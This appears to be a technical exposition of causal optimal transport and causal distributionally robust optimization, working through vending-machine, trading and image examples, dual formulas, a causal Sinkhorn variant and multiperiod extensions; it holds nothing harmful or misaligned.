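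Suppose a machine sells 10 cans on half of its days and 30 on the other half, and the temperature is always 20 degrees. The ground cost is the change in degrees plus the change in cans. In the adversary's target distribution, half the days have 19 degrees and 10 cans, and the other half have 21 degrees and 30 cans. An unrestricted plan can cool the low-sales days by one degree and warm the others by one degree, at a mean cost of 1. This plan is not causal, because the change in temperature depends on sales. A causal plan must split the low-sales days and the high-sales days between 19 and 21 degrees in the same proportions. Half the days then have the wrong sales for their new temperature and must change by 20 cans, so the mean cost is $1+10=11$.

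If the adversary only spreads the temperature over 19 and 21 degrees, with both sales figures equally likely at each, the causal plan costs 1, the same as the plain one. The restriction thus raises the cost of creating a link between temperature and sales that the data do not contain, but not the cost of changing the temperature alone.

Zhang and Wang draw the same contrast for continuous distributions. In their example, the covariate starts near 0, the outcome has peaks at $-1.5$ and $1.5$, and the target has peaks at $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$. When the covariate may respond to the outcome, points with a low outcome go mostly to the left peak and points with a high outcome to the right one, but under the restriction the covariate moves the same way for both groups.

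### An order of information, not a causal model

The idea comes from probability theory, where Lassalle (2013), in *Causal transference plans and their Monge-Kantorovich problems*, studied transport between random processes that unfold in time. In a causal plan, the share of mass that goes to any set of destinations at a given time must depend only on the starting process up to that time. Lassalle took the name from adapted processes, which never use future information and which probabilists also call causal. The condition already appeared in a 1971 criterion of Yamada and Watanabe for stochastic differential equations.

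Backhoff, Beiglböck and colleagues (2016), in *Causal transport in discrete time and applications*, worked out the version with separate time steps. With two steps, the covariate and then the outcome, their description of a causal plan is

$$X'=F_1(X,U_1),\qquad Z'=F_2(X,Z,U_2),$$

where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are random numbers independent of the starting point. They may depend on each other, which is how the new outcome can respond to the new covariate. These equations look like a structural causal model, but they describe how the adversary moves data, not how the world produces it. Backhoff and colleagues warn in a footnote that "causality" need not be taken literally here. Their example is the independent plan, which draws the destination without any regard to the starting point. It is always causal.

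Yang and colleagues justify their choice by saying that uncertainty about the weather can lead to uncertainty about demand, but not the other way round. This reason is causal, but their definition requires only that the two variables have an order.

In the model of age and education, the causality constraint on plans uses little of the causal structure. With age as the covariate, a causal plan may move a person from $(1,\,1.2)$ to $(2,\,1.2)$, although in the equations a rise of 1 in age raises education by 0.5. This move has a squared Euclidean cost of 1, while the move to $(2,\,1.7)$, which follows the equations, costs 1.25. The plan would still be allowed if education caused age. The constraint therefore differs from causality in Judea Pearl's sense, where a model predicts the effects of interventions.

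The order can also misdescribe a real shift. If the firm relocates the machines that sell badly, the new location depends on the old demand, so the actual change is not a causal plan. The ambiguity set may still contain the resulting distribution, because the independent plan, or some causal plan with a lower transport cost, also leads to it. But the causal distance can be far larger than the transport cost of the actual change, so a radius based on that cost may be too small.

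### The tilted segment

We can compare the two distances exactly using the vertical segment introduced earlier, on which the covariate is constant and the outcome is uniform between 0 and 1. Tilting the segment by an angle $\varepsilon$ about its lower end moves the point at height $s$ to $(s\sin\varepsilon,\,s\cos\varepsilon)$.

The cheapest plain plan is this rotation. For $p=2$ its mean cost is the average of $s^2\big(\sin^2\varepsilon+(1-\cos\varepsilon)^2\big)$ over $s$, which gives

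$$W_2^2=\tfrac{2}{3}(1-\cos\varepsilon).$$

The rotation is not causal, because the new covariate $s\sin\varepsilon$ depends on the old outcome $s$. In fact, only one causal plan exists. The old covariate is constant, so the condition requires the new covariate to be independent of the old outcome outright. On the tilted segment the covariate determines the outcome, so the new outcome must be independent of the old one as well. That leaves the independent plan, which pairs each starting height with a random point of the tilted segment. Averaging the squared distances and simplifying the formula of Yang and colleagues gives

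$$C_2^2=\tfrac{2}{3}-\tfrac{1}{2}\cos\varepsilon .$$

| Angle in radians | Plain Wasserstein distance | Causal transport distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.286 | 0.477 |
| 0.1 | 0.058 | 0.411 |
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.408 |
| Limit as the angle shrinks to 0 | 0 | 0.408 |

As the angle shrinks to zero, the plain distance also goes to zero, but the causal distance approaches $\sqrt{1/6}\approx 0.408$, where $1/6$ is the mean squared difference between two independent uniform draws from the interval. The causal distance is discontinuous at an angle of zero, where the two segments coincide and the distance is zero.

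A plain ball of radius $\delta$ around the vertical segment contains every segment tilted by up to $\sqrt3\,\delta$ radians, which is about one degree for a radius of 0.01. Every plain ball of positive radius therefore contains some tilted segments. On the vertical segment, the best forecast is 0.5, with a mean squared error of $1/12$, but on a tilted segment, however slight the tilt, a forecaster who knows the angle makes no error. A causal ball with a radius below 0.408 contains no tilted segments.

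Whether that is an advantage depends on where the small differences come from. If a thermometer's readings could drift with sales, for example because a busy machine heats its own sensor, the tilted distributions would be realistic, but the causal ball would exclude them.

### Colour images

Yang and colleagues also compare the two distances on pictures of a cat. They turn a 32-by-32-pixel image into a probability distribution in which pixel position is the covariate and colour channel (red, green or blue) is the outcome. The probability of each position and channel pair is the channel's brightness at that position divided by the total brightness.

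The example uses three variations of one picture of a cat. In the first, the cat shifts to another position. This is a causal plan because all the channels at a pixel move together. In the second, the cat stays where it is and its hue changes. This is also causal, because the plan leaves positions alone and may change colours freely. In the third, which is artificial, the red channel shows the shifted cat while green and blue show the original. The obvious plan moves only the red part, but the causal condition forbids this because the move of a position would then depend on its colour.

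| Variation of the original picture | Plain Wasserstein distance | Causal transport distance |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cat shifted | 2.434 | 2.543 |
| Hue changed | 2.109 | 2.161 |
| Only the red channel shifted | 0.677 | 7.489 |

The artificial picture is the closest to the original by the plain distance, because only about a third of the image has to move, but the farthest by the causal distance, at roughly three times the distance of the shifted cat. For each of the two natural variations, the plain and causal distances are nearly equal. In an earlier version of the paper, where Yang and colleagues weighted changes of colour differently, the plain distances were 2.303, 2.044 and 0.495 and the causal ones 2.767, 2.535 and 6.388. The ranking is the same, so it does not depend on that choice.

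A single picture of a cat illustrates the condition but is not evidence about the shifts that forecasters meet in practice. It does show that the condition has nothing to do with cause and effect, since a pixel's position does not cause its colour. The causal distance is large when outcomes that share a covariate value have to be moved to different covariate values.

### The direction of the plan

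The causal condition is not symmetric in the two ends of a plan, so the distance from $P$ to $Q$ can differ from the distance from $Q$ to $P$. *A note on the adapted weak topology in discrete time* (2022) points out that the causal distance is not a metric because of this asymmetry.

In the vending machine example, the causal distance from the 20-degree days to the days on which temperature reveals sales is 11, but the distance back is only 1. On the way back, each starting temperature has a single sales figure, so a rule that depends only on temperature can treat the two kinds of day differently. Warming the 19-degree days and cooling the 21-degree days is therefore a causal plan, even though it sends low-sales and high-sales days in different directions. The tilted segment behaves in the same way. Straightening it by 0.1 radians moves it 0.058 under either distance, while tilting it moves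 it 0.411 under the causal one. In both examples, the causal distance is larger when the plan makes the covariate more informative about the outcome than when it makes it less informative.

In distributionally robust learning, transport plans start from the nominal distribution. Yang and colleagues note that if every covariate value in the data occurs with only one outcome, every such plan is causal, and the causal ball is identical to the plain ball. This is usually the case when covariates are continuous measurements and the nominal distribution is the raw sample. The causal restriction has an effect only if the nominal distribution has several outcomes at the same covariate value. The vending machine example fits this condition better, because the firm observes many days of sales at each location and lacks data on new locations. Without such repeated observations, the analyst would first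 have to group similar covariate values or estimate the conditional distributions, and the ambiguity set would depend on the method chosen.

### Convexity when the nominal distribution comes first

An ambiguity set is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its members. Duality arguments rely on convexity, and the causal ball is convex when the plans start from the nominal distribution.

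If one causal plan takes $P$ to $Q_0$ and another takes $P$ to $Q_1$, we can combine them by following the second with probability $q$ and the first with probability $1-q$ from each starting point. The combined plan takes $P$ to the mixture $(1-q)Q_0+qQ_1$. Both original plans choose the new covariate by a rule that depends only on the old one, so the combined plan does too and is therefore causal. Its mean cost is the weighted average of their costs, so it is within the budget if they both are. Yang and colleagues prove a slightly stronger statement, in which $q$ may vary with the old covariate.

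Convexity also qualifies the result on tilted segments. A causal ball of radius 0.1 around the vertical segment has a budget of $0.1^2=0.01$. Moving the whole segment to a slightly tilted one uses about $1/6$, so the adversary can tilt about 6% of the mass and leave the rest in place. The causal ball therefore contains some distributions in which the covariate occasionally reveals the outcome. It limits the share of the data for which this happens, whereas the plain ball of the same radius lets the adversary tilt everything.

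The argument fails if the nominal distribution is the destination. Let $Q$ again be the distribution with 10 cans at 19 degrees and 30 cans at 21 degrees, and let $R$ have 30 cans at 19 degrees and 10 at 21. The causal distance from $Q$ to itself is 0, and the distance from $R$ to $Q$ is 2, since a causal plan can swap the two temperatures. An equal mixture of $Q$ and $R$ has both sales figures at each temperature. A causal plan from the mixture to $Q$ cannot use sales to choose the new temperature, so sales must change by 20 cans on half of the days, and the distance is 10. The set of distributions whose causal distance to $Q$ is at most 2 therefore contains $Q$ and $R$ but not their equal mixture.

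### Plans that are causal in both directions

A two-way causal plan satisfies the condition in both directions. Besides $X'\perp Z\mid X$ it requires

$$X\perp Z'\mid X',$$

so that, once the new covariate is known, the old covariate says nothing more about the new outcome. The cheapest such plan defines the adapted or nested distance, which is symmetric. For the vending machine, the independent plan is causal in both directions and costs 11, and no two-way causal plan can be cheaper, because each is also a one-way plan from the uninformative days.

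| Transport between the two kinds of days | Plain plan | One-way causal plan | Two-way causal plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| From uninformative to informative temperatures | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| From informative to uninformative temperatures | 1 | 1 | 11 |

*The fast rate of convergence of the smooth adapted Wasserstein distance* (2025) uses a pair of distributions of this shape to show why the plain Wasserstein distance is unsuitable for decisions that unfold over time. The two distributions have the same values at the second time and only slightly different values at the first, but in one of them the first value reveals the second.

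The second requirement can also raise the cost by a smaller amount. In an example of Backhoff and colleagues with squared costs, the minimum cost is 2.528 for one-way plans and 2.72 for two-way plans. The optimal one-way plan moves 24% of the mass from the covariate value 1 to $-1$ and keeps another 40% at $-1$. It assigns the outcome 2 to a third of the first group and a fifth of the second, so that 25% of the combined mass has this outcome, as the target distribution requires. The old covariate therefore still helps to predict the new outcome among points that now share the same covariate. A two-way plan does not allow this, so it must assign the outcome 2 to a quarter of each group, which requires more transport.

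The difference between the one-way and two-way distances matters less for convergence. One can make the one-way distance symmetric by combining its values in both directions, and *All Adapted Topologies are Equal* (2019) proves that a sequence of distributions converges in this symmetrised distance exactly when it converges in the two-way distance.

The difference matters more for an ambiguity set. The two-way ball is never larger than the one-way ball of the same radius, because every two-way plan is also a one-way plan, but it may not be convex. The distributions $Q$ and $R$ above are at a two-way distance of 2, since each temperature has a single sales figure in both. Their equal mixture is at a two-way distance of at least 10 from $Q$, so the two-way ball of radius 2 around $Q$ contains $R$ but not the mixture. *Data-driven Multistage Distributionally Robust Linear Optimization with Nested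 Distance* (Gao, Arora and Huang, 2022) uses two-way plans for decisions over several periods and names this lack of convexity as a main obstacle to computing the worst case. It describes the one-way ball of Yang and colleagues as a convex relaxation of the corresponding two-way problem. The one-way ball is easier to handle, but its worst-case loss is at least as high because it admits more distributions.

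## The worst case under the causal constraint

The dual formula for the worst-case loss over Yang and colleagues' causal ball contains the same operations as the formula for the plain ball, but in a different order.

A firm observes the covariate $x$, takes the decision $f(x)$ and then learns the outcome $z$. The decision rule $f$ is fixed, so we write the firm's loss as $\ell(x,z)$. The adversary again moves $(X,Z)$ to $(X',Z')$.

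### Deriving the dual

Take any multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$ and any causal plan with a mean cost of at most $\delta^p$. As in the plain case, the expected loss under this plan is at most

$$\lambda\delta^p+\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(X',Z')-\lambda\|X'-X\|^p-\lambda\|Z'-Z\|^p\big].$$

The rest of the derivation bounds the expectation in three steps, working backwards from the last choice the adversary makes.

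The new outcome comes last. It may depend on everything else, so the adversary can choose the best $z'$ for each new covariate $x'$ and old outcome $z$. This gives the gain

$$g_\lambda(x',z)=\sup_{z'}\big\{\ell(x',z')-\lambda\|z'-z\|^p\big\}.$$

The second step, the only one that uses the causal condition, averages this gain over the old outcome $Z$, given $X$ and $X'$. Under that condition, $X'$ gives no information about $Z$ beyond what $X$ gives, so $Z$ still has its nominal distribution given $X$, and the average is $\mathbb{E}_{Z|X}[g_\lambda(x',Z)]$.

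Finally, the adversary chooses the best $x'$ for each old covariate value. The result is

$$\text{causal:}\quad\inf_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\delta^p+\mathbb{E}_{X}\Big[\sup_{x'}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{Z|X}\big[g_\lambda(x',Z)\big]-\lambda\|x'-X\|^p\Big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

In the plain problem the new covariate may depend on the old outcome, so the supremum over $x'$ moves inside the average:

$$\text{plain:}\quad\inf_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\delta^p+\mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathbb{E}_{Z|X}\Big[\sup_{x'}\Big(g_\lambda(x',Z)-\lambda\|x'-X\|^p\Big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

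The causal adversary must choose one destination, or one distribution over destinations, for all points with the same covariate value, while the plain adversary can choose a different destination for each outcome. The causal worst-case value is therefore never larger than the plain one. The two are equal if, at each covariate value, a single destination $x'$ is best for the adversary across all outcomes that occur with that value.

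So far the causal formula is only an upper bound. Yang and colleagues prove that it is exact for every discrete nominal distribution and every measurable loss. The main case of their proof uses two multipliers, one slightly above the optimal value and one slightly below. The best plan for the higher multiplier stays within the budget, up to a small error, while the best plan for the lower one uses up the budget or exceeds it. Mixing the two plans in the right proportion uses almost exactly the whole budget. The mixture is still causal, for the same reason that the ball is convex.

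### A trader with an uninformative signal

Suppose a trader buys $x$ units of an asset when a signal equals $x$, and sells if $x$ is negative. If the price falls by $z$, the trader loses $xz$. In the data, the price falls or rises by 1 with equal probability, but the signal is always 0, so the nominal loss is 0. The ground cost is squared distance, so a radius of 0.1 gives a budget of 0.01.

The first step is the same in both problems. The best new outcome is $z'=z+x'/(2\lambda)$, and the gain is

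$$g_\lambda(x',z)=x'z+\frac{x'^2}{4\lambda}.$$

The plain adversary now maximises $x'z+x'^2/(4\lambda)-\lambda x'^2$ separately for $z=1$ and $z=-1$. For $\lambda>\tfrac12$, the maximum is $\lambda/(4\lambda^2-1)$ in both cases. Minimising the dual objective $0.01\lambda+\lambda/(4\lambda^2-1)$ gives $\lambda\approx 5.07$ and a worst-case loss of 0.1005.

The causal adversary averages first. The term $x'z$ cancels because the two outcomes are equally likely, and what remains is

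$$x'^2\Big(\frac{1}{4\lambda}-\lambda\Big).$$

Its supremum over $x'$ is 0 if $\lambda\ge\tfrac12$ and infinite otherwise. The dual minimises $0.01\lambda$ over $\lambda\ge\tfrac12$, so the worst-case loss is 0.005, half the squared radius.

| | Plain ball | Causal ball |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal $\lambda$ | 5.07 | 0.5 |
| $(0,\,1)$ moves to | $(0.0995,\ 1.0098)$ | $(0.0707,\ 1.0707)$ |
| $(0,\,-1)$ moves to | $(-0.0995,\ -1.0098)$ | $(0.0707,\ -0.9293)$ |
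| Worst-case loss | 0.1005 | 0.0050 |

The plain adversary makes the signal positive exactly when the price is about to fall, so the trader always bets the wrong way. The causal adversary cannot create this link by moving the signal. Its best plan uses half the budget to give the trader a position of 0.0707 units and the other half to make the price fall by 0.0707 on average.

The gap widens as the radius shrinks, because the plain value falls in proportion to $\delta$ and the causal value in proportion to $\delta^2$. Expanding the two duals for a smooth loss, squared Euclidean cost and small $\delta$ gives the general pattern. The worst-case loss exceeds the nominal loss by about

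$$\delta\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big\|\mathbb{E}[\nabla_x\ell\mid X]\big\|^2+\mathbb{E}\|\nabla_z\ell\|^2}$$

in the causal ball, while the plain ball has $\mathbb{E}\|\nabla_x\ell\|^2$ as the first term under the root. The two terms differ by the variance of the slope $\nabla_x\ell$ among people or days with the same covariate. For the trader the slope is $z$. It averages to zero, so all of it is variance of this kind, and the causal constraint removes the whole first-order effect.

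### The shape of the worst case

Yang and colleagues also describe the worst-case distribution. In their theorem, with at most one exception, each distinct covariate value in the data moves to a single new value and takes all its recorded outcomes with it. Each outcome may then shift separately. The exceptional value splits between two destinations, and all its outcomes split in the same proportion. At most one value needs to split because the budget is a single linear constraint. Once the candidate destinations are known, the adversary chooses the splitting proportions by solving a linear program, which has a solution where at most one proportion lies strictly between 0 and 1.

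The new distribution therefore has at most $K+1$ covariate values. If three equally likely outcomes shared an original covariate value, three equally likely outcomes share the new value. In the plain ball, observations with the same covariate value can move to different values, and the new value may then reveal the outcome, as it does for the trader.

Yang and colleagues describe this as preserving the conditional information structure, but the theorem preserves only the probabilities of the outcomes, not their values. If it increases the expected loss, the adversary can move three outcomes at one covariate value to a single number, so that the covariate then predicts the outcome perfectly. The transport cost of this move is higher the further apart the outcomes were.

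The theorem also requires the optimal $\lambda$ to be strictly greater than $\kappa$, the threshold below which the dual objective is infinite. This condition fails in the trading example, where both equal $\tfrac12$. Many worst cases still exist there. The adversary can move all the mass to the right, as in the table, all of it to the left, or a quarter of it twice as far. In other problems of this kind no worst case exists, and the adversary can only approach the supremum by moving a smaller and smaller share of the mass further and further away.

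### Decision rules that can be computed

So far the rule $f$ has been fixed. To train a rule, the learner must minimise the dual over both $f$ and $\lambda$. The supremum over $x'$ makes this hard in general, but Yang and colleagues identify two tractable classes.

The first consists of affine rules, $f(x)=B^\top x+b$, where the decision may be a vector. Assume that only covariates can move, and that the loss is affine in the decision, with slope $\beta(z)$. Let $p_k$ be the share of the data at the covariate value $x_k$, and let $\beta_k$ be the average slope there. With squared transport costs, minimising over $\lambda$ turns the worst-case loss into the nominal loss plus the penalty

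$$\delta\,\Big(\sum_{k}p_k\,\|B\beta_k\|_*^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

With unsquared costs, the penalty is $\delta$ times the largest $\|B\beta_k\|_*$. Both versions are convex in the rule, so standard solvers can handle them. A plain ball would replace the averages $\beta_k$ with the slope of each observation. For a trader who buys $bx$ units, the penalty is therefore $0.1\,|b|$ under the plain ball and zero under the causal ball, because price rises and falls cancel on average.

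If outcomes can also move and the loss is bilinear in the decision and the outcome, squared costs lead to a semidefinite program, a convex problem with matrix constraints. The program uses only the mean outcome at each covariate value. The causal problem is then the same as the plain problem for a sample with each group's outcomes replaced by their mean. The trading example confirms this. Replacing the outcomes $\pm1$ with 0 puts all the data at $(0,0)$, and the largest value of $xz$ within a mean squared distance of 0.01 is 0.005.

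The second class contains all decision rules, but it applies only when the decision is a single number, the loss is convex in that number, and the costs are unsquared ($p=1$). The learner first chooses decisions $w_1,\dots,w_K$ at the observed covariate values by solving a convex problem with $K+1$ unknowns, then extends them to all other values of $x$.

The extension works as follows. Let $\varphi_k(w)$ be the average gain from the outcomes at $x_k$ if the decision is $w$, and let $v_k$ be the most that the adversary can get from $x_k$ by leaving it alone or moving it to another observed value. A decision $w$ at a new point $x$ is safe with respect to $x_k$ if

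$$\varphi_k(w)-\lambda\|x-x_k\|\le v_k.$$

Because $\varphi_k$ is convex, the decisions that are safe with respect to $x_k$ form an interval. Any two of these intervals overlap. For $x_k$ and $x_j$, a mixture of $w_k$ and $w_j$, with weights that depend on how close $x$ is to each point, lies in both intervals by convexity and the triangle inequality. On a line, intervals that overlap in pairs all share a common point, so some decision is safe with respect to every $x_k$. The argument fails in a plane, where the three sides of a triangle meet in pairs but have no common point. Yang and colleagues prove that a rule is optimal if it stays within the shared interval at every $x$.

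In a simple example, two vending machines are 5 km apart. The first sells 10 or 12 cans a day with equal chance, and the second sells 20 or 22. The loss is the absolute difference between the order and demand, only locations can move, and the radius is 1 km. The best orders are 12 and 20, with $\lambda=1.6$ and a worst-case loss of 2.6 cans. Between the machines, the two intervals share a single point, which lies on the straight line from 12 to 20, so a machine 2 km from the first should get 15.2 cans. For a machine 2 km beyond the second, any order from 16.8 to 23.2 is optimal. The plain ball gives the same orders here because moving the first machine towards the second raises the loss for both of its demands, so treating them separately does not increase the worst-case loss.

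The nested suprema remain an obstacle outside these classes. Zhang and Wang point out that existing algorithms for the causal problem rely on special losses or a large $\lambda$.

### Covariates that never repeat

The trader's low worst-case loss depends on how precisely the signal is recorded. Suppose a more precise instrument records the signal as 0.001 on the days when the price fell and as $-0.001$ on the days when it rose. The causal worst-case loss then rises from 0.005 to 0.1015, while the plain one rises only from 0.1005 to 0.1015.

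| Nominal data | Nominal loss | Plain worst case | Causal worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes at signal 0 | 0 | 0.1005 | 0.0050 |
| Outcome 1 at 0.001, outcome $-1$ at $-0.001$ | 0.001 | 0.1015 | 0.1015 |

The same jump occurs when the gap between the two signals is a millionth, because it depends only on whether they are equal. When they differ, the adversary can move the falling-price cases to the right and the rising-price cases to the left, using a rule that depends only on the signal.

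This is an instance of the earlier result that the causal and plain balls are identical if no covariate value repeats in the sample. Given $X$, the old outcome $Z$ is then constant, and so independent of every random variable. Hence $X'\perp Z\mid X$ holds for every transport plan from the nominal distribution. The worst-case losses and the optimal rules are therefore also the same, for every loss and every radius. In the dual, the average over outcomes given $X$ has a single term, so taking the supremum before or after the average gives the same result.

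A few repetitions do not restore the effect of the constraint in full. Suppose the signal takes many values so close to 0 that their differences hardly matter, and let $M$ be the average, over these values, of the squared mean outcome. The same calculation as before gives the causal worst case

$$\inf_{\lambda>1/2}\Big\{\lambda\delta^2+\frac{M\lambda}{4\lambda^2-1}\Big\}.$$

If the price really moves independently of the signal and each signal value occurs $n$ times, $M$ is close to $1/n$, because small groups contain unequal numbers of rises and falls by chance.

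| Observations per signal value | Causal worst case at radius 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 (equal to the plain value) | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.013 |
| Unlimited | 0.005 |

With ten observations per value, the adversary can still inflict more than six times the loss it could if the analyst knew the true conditional distribution. It exploits the chance imbalance in each group as if it were a real link between signal and price.

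If even one covariate is continuous, every covariate vector in a raw sample is unique, because two independent draws from a continuous distribution are equal with probability zero. Even after rounding, few vectors may match. For example, three independent covariates with 100 equally likely values each have a million combinations, so a sample of 1,000 contains about 0.5 matching pairs on average.

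Collecting more data does not help either. If the signal varies continuously within a tiny interval around 0 and prices are independent coin flips, the causal worst case is close to 0.005 around the true distribution but stays near 0.1005 around the raw sample, however many days the trader observes. A firm that applies the causal formula to continuous data is therefore solving the plain problem, unless it first groups similar covariates.

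### The causal Sinkhorn version

Another weakness is that the worst case in the causal ball around a sample is concentrated on isolated points, although the real distribution of demand or prices is usually continuous. Zhang and Wang, whose paper first appeared in January 2026, add an entropy term that spreads out the worst-case distribution. The method's name comes from Sinkhorn's algorithm, the standard way to compute transport plans with such a term.

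Let $r(x',z'\mid x,z)$ be the density with which a plan spreads the mass from $(x,z)$ over its destinations. The causal Sinkhorn discrepancy is the $p$-th root of

$$\inf_{\text{causal plans}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\|X'-X\|^p+\|Z'-Z\|^p\big]+\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log r(X',Z'\mid X,Z)\big].$$

The second term, weighted by $\varepsilon>0$, grows without limit as the destinations concentrate on a point, so every distribution in the ambiguity set has a density. The nominal distribution is not in its own ambiguity set because the sample has no density.

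The ambiguity set is empty if the radius $\delta$ is too small. With one covariate, one outcome and squared costs, the budget left after the compulsory spreading is $\delta^2+\varepsilon\log(\pi\varepsilon)$, which must not be negative. For $\varepsilon=0.05$, the radius must therefore be at least 0.30. At the minimum radius, the only distribution in the set is the sample blurred by normal noise of variance $\varepsilon/2$ in each coordinate.

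In the dual, a soft maximum takes the place of each supremum. For a function $h$ of $x'$ or $z'$, write

$$\mathrm{S}_{u}\,h(u)=\lambda\varepsilon\,\log\int\exp\Big(\frac{h(u)}{\lambda\varepsilon}\Big)\,du,$$

which weighs all destinations, but large values of $h$ most heavily. Under conditions on the tails of the loss, and provided the budget constraint binds, the worst-case loss equals

$$\inf_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\delta^p+\mathbb{E}_X\Big[\mathrm{S}_{x'}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{Z|X}\big[\mathrm{S}_{z'}\big(\ell(x',z')-\lambda\|z'-Z\|^p\big)\big]-\lambda\|x'-X\|^p\Big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

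The formula takes a soft maximum over new outcomes, then averages over old outcomes, then takes a soft maximum over new covariates. This is the same order as in the dual of Yang and colleagues, and the objective converges to theirs as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, under a continuity condition.

The worst case is a mixture, over the data points, of Gibbs distributions, whose densities are proportional to the exponential of a score. For each data point, the adversary first draws a new covariate, with a score equal to the averaged soft gain minus the transport cost. This score does not depend on the old outcome. The adversary then draws a new outcome, with a score that depends on both the new covariate and the old outcome.

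For the trader with both outcomes at signal 0, setting $\varepsilon=0.001$ and the radius to 0.126 leaves a budget of 0.01 after the compulsory spreading. The new signal is then normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.078, and the adversary shifts the mean of the new outcome by 0.96 times the new signal. The worst-case loss is 0.0059, slightly above the 0.005 for the causal ball.

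To train a rule, Zhang and Wang fix $\lambda$ and treat it as a tuning parameter in place of the radius. The rule has to be smooth in its parameters, so they average decision trees whose branches send the input left or right with some probability. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent is biased here because the objective contains logarithms of averages, and the expected logarithm of a sample average differs from the logarithm of the true mean. Their algorithm reduces this bias by drawing a batch of outcome shifts at each step and keeping a running estimate of the remaining inner average for each observed covariate value.

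The algorithm provably finds a point where the expected squared gradient is at most $\eta^2$ in $O(\eta^{-4})$ iterations, using $O(\eta^{-5})$ samples and as many gradient computations. Halving $\eta$ thus multiplies the bound on iterations by 16 and the bound on samples by 32. For standard stochastic gradient descent on problems without nested averages, $O(\eta^{-4})$ samples are enough. The objective is nearly flat at the point found, which need not be a global minimum. The bounds also omit large constants. If the loss is at most $B$, the analysis involves factors of $\exp(B/(\lambda\varepsilon))$. For $B=1$, $\lambda=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, this factor is about $2\times10^{17}$, so the rates are a poor guide to running time when $\varepsilon$ is small.

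The entropy term does not remove the coincidence with the non-causal problem. The dual of the Sinkhorn problem without the causal constraint is

$$\inf_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\delta^p+\mathbb{E}_X\,\mathbb{E}_{Z|X}\Big[\mathrm{S}_{x'}\Big(\mathrm{S}_{z'}\big(\ell(x',z')-\lambda\|z'-Z\|^p\big)-\lambda\|x'-X\|^p\Big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

Again, the two formulas differ only in where they average over outcomes. If each covariate value has a single outcome, the average has one term and the formulas are identical. Zhang and Wang acknowledge this and, in their experiments, solve only one of the two problems when covariates do not repeat.

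In the trading example, a small gap between covariates still greatly increases the worst case, even when the adversary spreads the mass. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and the same remaining budget of 0.01, separating the two signals by 0.002 raises the causal Sinkhorn worst case from 0.0059 to 0.1015, although the adversary spreads each point over a standard deviation of about 0.022, eleven times the gap. This happens because the entropy term blurs where the mass arrives, while the causal condition depends on which outcomes share a covariate value before transport.

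## Decisions over several periods

A firm that restocks every week sees new data between one decision and the next. The causal condition extends to such problems by applying at every date. Let $X=(X_1,\dots,X_T)$ be the original path and $X'=(X'_1,\dots,X'_T)$ the path to which the adversary moves it. The transport plan is causal if, for every $t<T$,

$$(X'_1,\dots,X'_t)\perp(X_{t+1},\dots,X_T)\mid(X_1,\dots,X_t).$$

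A causal plan that does not split points has the form $X'_t=\psi_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)$, so $X'_t$ may depend on the original path only up to date $t$. When $T=2$, this is the earlier condition for a covariate and an outcome. A two-way causal plan also satisfies the condition with $X$ and $X'$ exchanged. Unless otherwise stated, the ground cost below is $\sum_t|X_t-X'_t|^p$.

### A bet on two similar processes

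Two processes start at 0. The first stays at 0 at time 1, then jumps to $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability at time 2. The second moves to $e$ or $-e$ with equal probability at time 1, where $e$ is a small positive number, and then to $1$ from $e$ or to $-1$ from $-e$ at time 2. At time 1 a bettor sees the current value and chooses a stake $a$ between $-1$ and $1$. At time 2 the bettor earns $a(X_2-X_1)$, where $X_t$ is the value of the process at time $t$.

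On the first process, the bettor earns nothing on average, whatever the stake. On the second, a stake of 1 after $e$ and $-1$ after $-e$ earns $1-e$ for certain. The plain Wasserstein distance for $p=1$ is only $e$, because moving the middle value of each path by $e$ turns one process into the other. As $e$ shrinks, this distance goes to 0, but the bettor's best average earnings stay at 0 on the first process and approach 1 on the second. Bartl and Wiesel (2022), in *Sensitivity of multiperiod optimization problems with respect to the adapted Wasserstein distance*, attribute such jumps to the information that a process reveals, which can allow very different strategies on two processes with nearly the same paths.

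A causal plan from the first process to the second cannot match the sign at time 1 to the end value, so half of the mass must change its end value by 2, and the transport cost is $1+e$. In the reverse direction, the transport cost is only $e$ under a one-way causal plan, but $1+e$ under a two-way plan.

This asymmetry matters when the bettor knows the new process and can choose a new strategy for it. If the second process is the nominal one, the one-way causal ball of radius $e$ contains the first process, so the bettor's best earnings can fall from $1-e$ to 0 within the ball even when $e$ is very small. The two-way ball of the same radius excludes the first process. Bartl and Wiesel use the two-way distance because, under suitable conditions on the problem, the best achievable value changes at most in proportion to it.

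In the min-max problem of distributionally robust learning, by contrast, the learner fixes the rule before the adversary moves. The loss is then a fixed function $\ell(x_1,\dots,x_T)$ of the path, and its worst case is easier to compute.

### Splitting the worst case into single periods

Jiang (2024), in *Duality of causal distributionally robust optimization*, proves that the worst-case loss over the causal ball of radius $\delta$ equals $\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\{\lambda\delta^p+U(\lambda)\}$, where

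$$U(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{X_1}\sup_{x'_1}\,\mathbb{E}_{X_2|X_1}\sup_{x'_2}\cdots\,\mathbb{E}_{X_T|X_1,\dots,X_{T-1}}\sup_{x'_T}\Big\{\ell(x')-\lambda\sum_t|x'_t-X_t|^p\Big\}.$$

For $T=2$, this is Yang and colleagues' dual. The theorem holds for any nominal distribution, provided the loss is measurable and integrable under that distribution and the ground cost is zero only between identical points.

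The proof has two parts. First, the worst-case loss is again concave in the budget, which leads to the search over $\lambda$. Second, a causal plan is equivalent to a sequence of one-period plans. At each date, $X_t$ follows its nominal distribution given the original past, regardless of the adversary's earlier moves, and the adversary then picks $x'_t$. The calculation can therefore start at the last date and work backwards.

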